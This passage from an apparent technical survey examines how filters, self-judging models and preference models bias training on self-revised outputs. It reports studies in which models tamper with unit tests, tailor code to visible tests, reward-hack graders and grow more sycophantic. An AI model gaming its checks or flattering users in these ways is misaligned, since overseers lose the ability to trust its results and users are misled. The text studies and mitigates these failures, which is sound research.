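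If no revision passes for a prompt, the cause may be a bad test rather than a hard problem. Further retries will then favour revisions that happen to guess an unstated detail. It is worth reading a few of the tests for such prompts before dropping the prompts or using more computing power on them.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect on training, using reinforcement learning rather than filtered revisions. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on sets of 512 tasks and tested it on tasks from other repositories. The original and audited sets were nearly equal in difficulty. Each result in the table is an average over three runs.

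| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than training on the original tasks. Scores from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but when the two benchmarks were averaged, every audited run gained more than every original run. Replacing the tasks that the model never solved did not give this benefit. Those tasks had hardly influenced training, because GRPO uses a task only when some attempts at it pass and others fail. The harm came from tasks with faulty tests that the model sometimes passed.

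The extra tests in the last row targeted wrong fixes. They covered 143 of the 512 tasks and changed the scores by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs. This is only weak evidence that wrong fixes do little harm, because the new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes in a sample from training. Some wrong fixes also pass the benchmarks' own tests, so the scores cannot show whether the model wrote fewer of them.

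Rejecting a correct fix by mistake should do less damage in filtered fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. If a correct fix fails a bad test while other attempts pass, GRPO makes the model less likely to produce that fix, whereas a filter only leaves it out of the training data. Wrong fixes that pass the tests are a problem for both methods.

### Honest mistakes and reusable shortcuts

A program can also pass because the model tampered with the check instead of solving the problem. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this using a version of the Countdown game in which a model can tamper with the test as well as write a solution. A separate, exact check shows whether the model solved the puzzle.

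The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these had passed without solving the puzzle. Nobody had asked o4-mini to take this shortcut, but it sometimes did when it could not find a real solution.

This filter had a precision of 98.8%. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned other models on the solutions it kept, and at first these models almost never took the shortcut. The researchers then trained them further by reinforcement learning, using the same tests for the reward. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B came to use the shortcut in most of their answers, with Qwen2.5-7B reaching 96% in its final evaluation. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. None of these models had learned the shortcut from reinforcement learning alone.

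When the researchers removed the 1.2% before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B hardly used the shortcut during reinforcement learning. It genuinely solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried.

These training examples came from another model, and the damage appeared only during reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show that a single round of filtered self-revision would be harmful. But developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and if they reuse the same tests, a flaw that looked negligible in the kept set may grow. People would have to check a large sample to find a fault this rare, as a later section explains.

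*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found no such growth in reinforcement learning when it compared models trained on the original MBPP tests with models trained on the extended ones. In the main experiment, reward was 8.4 percentage points higher under the original tests, but after 400 steps the models' scores on new problems differed by only 0.2 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests stayed at about 15% throughout. Runs of 800 steps with two other models showed no growth either, although the evidence from one was too weak to rule out a moderate rise.

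The results most likely differ because the kinds of error differ. The wrong programs in the MBPP study were genuine attempts to solve the problems, and they failed in different ways. On the problem that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong differed from one another. Correct programs earned the same reward as wrong ones, so the reward usually gave the wrong ones no advantage in training. In Countdown-Code, by contrast, the same shortcut works on every puzzle, including those the model cannot solve, and each success makes the model more likely to use it again.

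Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude in their review that errors a model can learn to trigger do the most harm, while other errors tend to have limited effects or wear accuracy down gradually. The MBPP study also differs from Countdown-Code in that its models were smaller, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, could not alter the tests and had not first been fine-tuned on examples of a shortcut. The experiment with the word "python", described earlier, is more direct evidence because the researchers controlled the kind of error.

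A developer can guard against tampering by running each revision against a clean copy of the tests that the model cannot change. Comparing the files before and after revision also shows whether the model altered anything it should have left alone. If the model sees some of the tests while revising, the filter should use tests the model has not seen. After the training described above, Qwen2.5-7B also began tailoring programs to the visible tests on HumanEval, a different coding benchmark. A monitor model judged that 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were tailored to them, up from 3% before training.

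The remedy for honest mistakes is better tests, and a small audit can show where to add them. Before training, the MBPP study sampled 16 programs per problem and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. This share was a good predictor of where training would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 training problems would have removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs, though some of those repairs would be to the extended tests. A developer could run the same audit on a sample of revisions before training on any of them.

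## When the same model revises and judges

When no verifier is available, the model that wrote a revision is often the cheapest judge of it. Refine-n-Judge uses the same model for both tasks, as does the self-verification that Qi and colleagues tested. This risks self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output more highly than it deserves.

### Bias or good judgement

A judge that usually prefers its own answers may simply be right. Suppose a model compares 100 of its answers with another model's, and its own answer is better in 70 cases. It picks its own answer in 65 of those 70, and also in 15 of the 30 cases where the other answer was better. It has awarded itself 80 wins and earned 70:

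bias = unearned wins − missed wins = 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) uses this split and argues that only the unearned wins, which are false positives in a filter, can be self-preference.

Counting a judge's unearned wins requires an independent verdict. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the combined votes of three unrelated models as a gold label for open-ended tasks. Their DBG score is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the gold win rate. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself 52.3% of the wins. The gold win rate was 54.5%, so Qwen had underrated itself. Llama gave Qwen only 50.0%, so comparing the two judges without the gold label would have wrongly suggested that Qwen favored its own answers. The gold labels are imperfect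 too, and agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 sampled pairs.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared GPT-4's choices with human preferences from a large collection of chatbot comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. As a filter, it would have kept 58% of its own answers that people judged worse.

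Even a perfect gold label doesn't separate self-preference from poor judgment on hard questions. A model tends to write bad answers to questions it finds hard, and it also judges answers to those questions badly, whoever wrote them. To control for this, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's own inferior answers with equally inferior ones from another model and asked the judge again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

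| Judge and task | Average probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, competition mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, general instructions | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, an average of only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control, but the share varied widely by model. Many small models had no excess self-preference, while several large ones kept a third or more of theirs.

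The control also changes how to read Chen and colleagues' finding that larger models are less biased, with DBG scores of 41.7% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1% for the 14B version. A judge that picks at random gives itself half the wins, so if its own answers are nearly always worse, it gets a very high DBG score without favouring either side. The 0.5B model's results, in the first row of the table, look just like random picks.

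Current models show little self-preference in at least one blind test. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten rated their own higher on average, but the models that rated their own selections highly tended to get high ratings from the others too. The researchers adjusted for this and for each judge's severity, and dropped two judges that gave almost everything the same score. The remaining difference between models' ratings of their own selections and of others' was 0.003 points. However, the models wrote no prose in this test, and prose may be what allows a judge to recognize its own work.

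### Where the preference comes from

One proposed cause of self-preference is that judges recognise their own text. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) had judges compare a right and a wrong answer to a reading question, and separately asked them which answer they had written. When the judge's own answer was wrong, the correlation between recognising it and preferring it was 0.63.

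Telling a judge that it is the author also affects its scores. When Chae and colleagues labelled a selection as the judge's own, it scored 0.43 points higher than when they attributed it to another language model, regardless of who had made it. All ten judges gave higher scores when told the selection was their own. In a follow-up with full research proposals, the overall rating rose by about 0.2 points out of 10, though the rating for feasibility fell slightly.

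Another possible explanation for self-preference is familiar wording. A text has low perplexity for a model if the model can easily predict each next word, as it usually can with its own text. Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and about equally whether or not the models had written them. If familiarity is the cause, authorship would matter only because it makes the wording familiar. However, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) later found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that self-preference was less related to perplexity than to self-recognition and answer length. Familiarity can even be useful in a filter, as when Llama-2 selected better training summaries for itself than Llama-3 did.

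Shared blind spots are probably the cause that matters most for self-revision, as in the earlier example of a filter with the same misconception as the reviser. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that models favour their own wrong answers particularly on questions they tend to answer badly. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model judged pairs of answers in which the better one had benefited from user feedback. It chose the better answer 87.7% of the time on questions where it could have fixed the problem without the feedback, and 72.2% of the time on questions where it could not.

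Pombal and colleagues give a more extreme example. They had models judge whether programs would pass particular unit tests, then checked the answers by running the code. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when judging its own program as when judging an unrelated model's. The ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty groups and zero in the easiest. Grouping by difficulty accounts for programs that all judges find hard, but not for problems that GPT-5 in particular misreads, both when writing the program and when judging it. Such misreadings seem a more likely explanation than a bias toward its own code.

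### What cancels when both texts are the model's own

Most of these experiments compare a model's answer with someone else's, but in self-revision the model usually wrote both texts. If the judge adds the same bonus to everything it wrote, the bonus cancels in the difference between the two scores. This bias should therefore do little harm under the pairwise and margin rules. It does not cancel under an absolute threshold, where a half-point bonus lets in revisions that should have scored up to half a point below the threshold. It also does not cancel when the originals come from elsewhere, as many do in Refine-n-Judge.

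A preference for the model's latest style can also remain after the subtraction. The original may come from an earlier version of the model or from a prompt that produced a different tone, while the revision reflects how the model writes when it revises to address its own critique.

Blind spots are a worse problem when the same model revises and judges, because it has already removed the faults it could detect. The faults that remain are disproportionately ones it misses. A model that catches 80% of the faults in unfamiliar text will probably catch far fewer in text it has just corrected.

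A developer could measure this by adapting Roytburg and colleagues' control. For a sample of originals, the developer would collect bad revisions by the model and equally bad ones by another model, then compare how often the judge approves each kind. None of the studies in this section does exactly that.

### Self-bias over ten rounds

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of self-judged revision. Six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, then listed the errors in their own translations and revised them, for up to ten rounds. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model scored it higher. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with 5 points deducted for each major error and 1 for each minor one.

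Xu and colleagues used two statistics. Write xᵢ for the model's score for translation i minus its true score. Bias is the average of the xᵢ. Distance skewness measures how lopsided they are around zero:

distance skewness = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|

where both sums run over all pairs. Errors of −2 and +2 give 0, because overrating and underrating mirror each other. If the model overrates every translation by exactly 2 points, the result is 1. Errors of −1, −1 and +2 have zero bias but a skewness of 0.25, so the second statistic picks up an imbalance that the first one misses.

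For 50 of the Yoruba sentences, a graduate student scored the translations by three of the models before revision and after ten rounds.

| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Skewness before | Skewness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

The human scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations. In one example, a sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes was translated as one about rats that had developed it. GPT-4 and the human both scored this −11. Two revisions changed "he added" to "he elaborated" but left the meaning wrong. GPT-4 then rated the translation error-free, while the human still gave it −11. Revised translations did become more fluent and easier to understand according to an automatic metric, and the models' scores may partly reflect this.

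Some of the growth in bias would occur without any self-preference. If a judge's scores are noisy, a rule that keeps a revision whenever its score rises will keep some revisions that scored too high by chance, and after ten rounds the scores of the remaining texts will overstate their quality. Selecting the best of many samples has the same effect. When Llama-2-7B chose among 32 of its own translations instead of writing one, its bias rose from 8.8 to 20.9.

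Noise cannot explain the bias before the first revision. General leniency cannot either, at least for GPT-4 and Gemini, because both scored translations from an outside system lower than they deserved. When Xu and colleagues had each model rephrase those translations in its own words, quality fell, but the models rated the new versions as better. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether models prefer their own latest style, and it suggests that they do, or at least did in 2024.

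### A test with machine-checked fixes

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts. The study used IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capitals or including a certain word. Each of the 85 drafts broke at least one instruction, and the program confirmed that a small edit fixed the violation without breaking another instruction.

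The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, so the draft was actually its own and not just labeled as such. A model from a different family made the same decision in a new conversation, where the draft had no named author. Both models made each decision three times.

Models judging fixes to their own drafts rejected 15.3% of the verified fixes, compared with 20.4% for the other models. The difference is −5.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the test found no sign that models defend their own drafts. Of the 39 reasons they gave for rejecting a fix, 38 were supposed flaws in the edit, such as a spoiled rhyme in a limerick, and one was a plain preference for the original.

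The gap is hard to interpret because the comparison models differed greatly in strictness. Rejection rates for the author models were between 13.7% and 17.5% in all four families, but those for the comparison models ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. Guey and Bougault chose mid-tier models because the strongest ones make too few mistakes on IFEval, and the instructions were simple enough for a single edit to satisfy. Judging an argument or a style leaves much more room for bias than checking such instructions.

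Every edit in the main test was good, so the experiment measures only the true-positive rate, which was about 85% for authors and 80% for other models. It doesn't measure how often a model accepts bad revisions, which is the more likely way for a self-judging filter to fail.

### Training on self-refined answers

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Africa and Mani (2026) examined what happens when a model with a known fault trains on answers it has revised or scored itself. They first fine-tuned open models to have one of several faults. The sycophantic models, for example, confirmed a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. In the self-refinement condition, each model drafted an answer, reviewed it, and trained on an improved version. In the self-rewarding condition, it scored its answer from 0 to 5 and trained on the answer with the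 score attached. Neither method discarded any answers, so the study tested self-review and self-scoring, not filtering.

Self-refinement raised the rate of sycophancy by 7.8 percentage points, and self-rewarding raised it by 6.0. But self-refinement reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test or grader) by roughly 10 to 12 points and emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour that follows training on narrow bad examples) by about 5.

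To test whether revision mattered, Africa and Mani also trained models on unrevised first answers. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and sycophancy by only 0.7. Training on the model's own output, revised or not, therefore seems to weaken some faults, while the review step increases sycophancy. They attribute this to sycophantic answers following a stable template of agreement and praise, whereas reward hacks vary widely. A sycophantic model reviewing such an answer may fail to detect the fault.

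It is uncertain how large the danger is for an ordinary pipeline, because the faults were artificial, results varied widely between runs, and sycophancy rose mainly in models without instruction training. Across the methods tested, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models and fell by an average of 0.2 points in their instruction-tuned versions. However, a separate measure of compliance with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113. Developers should therefore repeat safety tests after training a model on self-revisions, even if it passed them before.

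### Remedies and their measured effects

Disguising the judge's own answer helps a little. Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words of that answer with synonyms. When the judge's answer was wrong, this led four additional judges from different developers to choose the right answer 3 to 7 percentage points more often. Mistral-Small, for instance, rose from 26.8% to 33.5%. Accuracy over all cases rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

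They then tried to remove the difference in style entirely by having the judge paraphrase the competing answer, but this made self-preference worse. Without that difference, the judges apparently chose the answer they agreed with, and rewording cannot change that. Chen and colleagues had more success when a third model rewrote both answers in the same style. With one style, this cut Qwen2.5-7B's DBG score from 8.4% to 5.9%. In self-revision, the same model writes both texts, so there is no author to hide, but rewriting both in a neutral style could remove a preference for the latest style. It could also remove real improvements in style, so it suits revisions meant to change content.

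Asking the judge to reason before its verdict has produced mixed results. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues, using their stricter control, found inconsistent effects, including increased self-preference in Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from more reasoning on IFEval.

A judge from another family removes direct authorship and some of the shared blind spots. In Pombal and colleagues' coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to pass a failed test in its own program as in an unrelated model's, so an equally accurate outside judge would make noticeably fewer such errors. Accuracy often differs more than that, though. Judges' verdicts in the same test were right between 46% and 97% of the time, and a weak outsider would be a poor replacement for a strong insider.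 Different families can also have similar habits. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, even when they did not write the answers. And when Africa and Mani selected training answers with an outside preference model, sycophancy still rose. (Panels of several judges come up in a later section.)

Outside evidence has the clearest effect, because it can expose an error that every model involved would miss. Xu and colleagues replaced self-feedback with error reports from a tool that had access to a human reference translation. The reports gave the location, type and severity of each error but no correction. Bias was much lower than with self-feedback, and measured translation quality improved over five rounds. In the example with the mice, the human score for GPT-4's translation rose from −11 to −1 after two revisions.

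Few pipelines have a reference translation for every prompt, and this experiment helped the reviser as well as the judge. But a developer can often give the judge something the reviser didn't have, such as a source document, a worked solution or a program's output. If nothing like that exists, the judging should at least happen in a new conversation, without telling the judge who wrote either text.

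## How a filter's biases enter the training data

Besides self-preference, a filter can reward length, flattery or a confident tone rather than quality. Such a bias changes the training data even if every accepted revision is good, so a developer who checks only their quality will miss it.

### The change in a feature's average

Let φ be any measurable feature of a revision, such as its length, or a marker that equals 1 if the revision opens with flattery and 0 if it doesn't. Let a be the probability that the filter accepts the revision, and write E[·] for an average over all revisions. Each revision enters the kept set in proportion to a, so the average of φ in the kept set is E[φ·a] / E[a]. Subtracting the average before filtering gives

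E[φ | kept] − E[φ] = ( E[φ·a] − E[φ]·E[a] ) / E[a] = Cov(φ, a) / E[a]

The change is the covariance between the feature and the acceptance probability, divided by the overall acceptance rate.

Suppose 1,000 revisions are equally good and 300 of them open by flattering the user. The filter accepts 80% of the flattering revisions and 50% of the others, so it keeps 240 and 350. Flattering revisions now make up 240 of the 590 kept, or 40.7%, up from 30%. The formula gives the same answer. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.063, and dividing by the acceptance rate of 0.59 gives a rise of 10.7 percentage points. If no revision contained flattery, the factor 0.3 × 0.7 would be zero and the share would not rise, because the filter only selects from what the model wrote.

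Training on the original whenever the filter rejects a revision reduces the effect of the filter's bias. If one original in ten opens with flattery, the 410 originals in this example add 41 flattering answers, for a total of 281 in 1,000. If the filter had accepted 59% of revisions at random, the total would have been 218. The bias therefore adds 6.3 percentage points, which is the covariance between acceptance and flattery, not divided by the acceptance rate.

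In real data the revisions differ in quality, and a feature can become more common for a good reason. Picking the longest refinement worked well for Scheurer and colleagues because their original summaries left things out. If q is a revision's quality, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(φ, a) = E[ Cov(φ, a | q) ] + Cov( E[φ | q], E[a | q] )

The first term is the filter's bias, its preference for the feature among equally good revisions. The second term arises because good revisions have more or less of the feature than poor ones, and even a perfect filter would produce it. A jump in average length after filtering therefore does not establish a bias, but it is a reason to compare long and short revisions of similar quality.

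### How the feature spreads to other prompts

The same parameters produce the answers to every prompt, and an opening such as "What a thoughtful question" hardly depends on what the user asked. Fine-tuning that makes this opening more likely after one prompt therefore tends to make it more likely after others, including prompts for which neither the original nor the revision contained flattery. If flattery in the kept set occurred only with certain kinds of prompt, the model could learn that restriction, but might not do so perfectly.

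OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward whose bias spread beyond the prompts it was applied to. The reward, which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, turned out to favour metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the data sets that OpenAI audited, it scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problems. OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions of these creatures increased in answers to those prompts, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers to prompts without the instructions.

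The habit was still far more common where OpenAI had rewarded it. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in ChatGPT's other responses. Some of the difference comes from the personality's instructions, which asked for playful language.

Reinforcement learning started the habit, but OpenAI also found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training a model on its own outputs makes it more likely to repeat the habits in them. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI did not measure how much of this came from the fine-tuning data. To fix the problem, it removed the reward and filtered out training examples containing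 creature words, which is much easier than filtering out a tone.

### Why measuring a bias takes two rewrites

A developer could test whether a filter rewards flattery by comparing its scores for answers with and without flattery. But flattering answers may also be longer or better written, which could also affect their scores. The developer could instead have a model add flattery to a plain answer or remove it from a flattering one, but models change other things when they rewrite.

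Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated the problem using a feature that should not matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that began with one. A preference model gave one of these reviews a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Judging by this rewrite alone, beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but the corrected typos could explain some or all of the difference.

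Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the review back so that it began with a vowel, and this version, which had no typos either, also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the correct effect of zero. The general estimate is

effect = average of [ score of the version rewritten to have the feature − score of the version rewritten to lack it ]

where one version has gone through a single rewrite and the other through two. The original's score does not enter the calculation.

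The method is exact if two assumptions hold. The rewriter's side effects must be the same whether it adds or removes the feature, and they must change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a model asked to lengthen an answer may add real information. In tests where the true effect was close to zero, the method's estimate stayed close to zero however strongly Reber and colleagues correlated the feature with something else, while estimates from simple comparisons moved away from zero. On several leading preference models, the measured effect of length was much smaller than a simple comparison suggested. Reber and colleagues argue that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

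Comparing a self-revision's score with the original's has the same flaw as using a single rewrite, because the revision can change several things at once. If the reviser adds flattery and also tidies the grammar, a higher score is only weak evidence that the filter scores flattery higher.

### Biases measured in preference models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used double rewriting to test five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o produce a pair of answers to each of 100 questions, with the feature exaggerated in one answer. Three people compared each pair, and their majority vote served as the human preference. The researchers then tested three model judges and four preference models trained on the same public data.

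Averaged over the five features, the preference models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness the figure was above 50%, worse than chance. The preference models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs and the one with lists in 89.5%. Despite this strong preference for lists, they disagreed with people least often on that feature, in about 15% of pairs, because people usually preferred the lists too. A filter's preference for a feature is a bias only to the extent that it differs from what the developer wants.

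The model judges chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for both people and the preference models. A developer who replaces a preference model with a judge may therefore exchange one bias for a bias toward sycophancy.

Small imbalances in the training comparisons are one likely source of these biases. When only one of the two answers in a comparison used jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used list formatting, they chose it 65.5% of the time. Across the test pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a preference model's choices. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found earlier that a preference model could develop a strong formatting bias when less than 1% of its training data was biased. It also reports that GPT-4, human evaluators and top preference models of the time all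 favoured lists, links, bold text and emojis.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five preference models, including the one then leading RewardBench 2. Most of the test questions had known answers, which makes errors easier to identify than when comparing opinions.

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems and compared an incorrect solution with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct solution more often when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred the short incorrect solution to the long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. Such a model, used as a filter, would be biased against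 revisions that add needed explanation.

All five models penalised expressed uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Given the same wrong answer with and without the hedge, every model preferred the version without it. A filter that uses such a model is therefore likely to reject a revision that adds warranted doubt to an overconfident answer.

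To test whether the preference model favors answers that agree with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which it scored the correct answer highest. They then added the user's suggestion to the prompt and scored the answers again. Ideally, the correct answer would still score highest, whether the user's suggestion was right or wrong.

| Preference model | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user |
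|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |

AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the right answer highest on all of these questions, but once a user suggested otherwise, it scored a different answer highest more than half the time. A developer would not have seen this problem from overall benchmark accuracy, because the model is among the stronger ones on RewardBench 2.

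The weakest bias they found was towards the style of particular model families. They measured how predictable each of 4,800 answers was to one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the preference models' scores. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for individual language models. Much of this bias, like self-preference, should cancel when the filter compares two texts by the same model.

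The measured biases differ between filters. Some models favor longer text and others favor shorter text, and sycophancy is much worse in some than in others. The developer therefore has to measure the biases of the filter that the pipeline will use, on the kind of text it will judge.

### When best-of-n selection amplifies sycophancy

If the developer samples several revisions and keeps the one with the highest score, a version of the covariance formula still applies. Let U be a revision's position in the ranking of all the revisions the model might write for that prompt, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. A revision with position U beats N − 1 random rivals with probability U^(N−1). From this, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the change in the average of any feature:

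change from picking the best of N = N · Cov(φ, U^(N−1))

For a yes-or-no feature such as agreeing with a user's false belief, best-of-N selection makes agreement more common exactly when the average of U^(N−1) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones, where U is an answer's percentile rank from 0 to 1. For N = 2, this means comparing the two groups' average ranks. For larger N, the highest-ranked answers count for more.

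The average rank can therefore be misleading. Suppose 20% of answers agree with the false belief, with half of these in the top tenth of the ranking and half in the bottom tenth. Agreeing and correcting answers then have the same average rank, and picking the best of two leaves agreement at 20%. But picking the best of four gives an agreeing answer 34% of the time, because there is a 34% chance that at least one of the four comes from the top tenth.

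Shapira and colleagues measured how common such preferences are, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public preference models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

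They then applied best-of-N selection to ordinary answers from a different model. Sycophancy increased with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and decreased on the rest. Scores on a separate set of answers therefore predicted the direction of the change before any selection. A filter can reduce sycophancy overall while increasing it on a third of prompts, so developers should check the two groups separately. The effect is small where the model almost never agrees with the false belief, because there are few sycophantic answers to select.

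### Correcting a bias can create another

Retraining the preference model on examples that penalise a known bias can reduce it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature and rewrote only the rejected answer to exaggerate that feature. After retraining, the model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length.

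Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The preference models had not favoured these features more than people did, so the new examples pushed them too far the other way. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed, which means the benchmark showed neither the improvements nor the overcorrections.

Fein and colleagues tried to correct the preference model's biases without retraining it. For length, they averaged its internal activations separately over padded and concise answers, used the difference between the averages as the direction for length, and removed the component along that direction before the model computed its score. The method reduced the biases toward long answers and against uncertainty with little loss of accuracy. It failed for sycophancy because the same activations reflected agreement with users whether the users were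 right or wrong.

A correction can fix the bias it targets and still cause harm elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a Skywork preference model and penalized each token to discourage long answers.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
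| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

Training without the length penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy from the untrained model's levels, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. The penalty did not change accuracy on a multiple-choice test, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have concluded that the correction had worked. A likely explanation is that hedging takes words, so a penalty on length discourages it, and the preference model already favoured confident answers.

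Correcting one of a filter's biases can introduce a new bias into the training data, even in a single round of filtering. Suppose half of a set of equally good revisions hedge and are longer as a result. A filter that favors length but penalizes hedging might accept 60% of both kinds, because its two biases cancel out. If the developer corrects only for length, the filter might accept 50% of the hedged revisions and 70% of the others. Unhedged revisions would then make up about 58% of the kept set instead of 50%.

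Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the true quality of every test answer is known, because the outcome depends on which answers the trained model tends to write. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to confirm success. They recommend applying the corrected preference model, through best-of-n selection or a short training run, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers as well as correctness. For a revision filter, an easy first step is to compare these features in the revisions it keeps before and after the correction.

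Fixing a long list of known faults at once may not be enough either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write counselling replies using a preference model built from psychologists' judgements. The preference model's scores kept rising, but results on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 out of 6 and then fell to about 3.39. On new conversations, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel experiment on fiction, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

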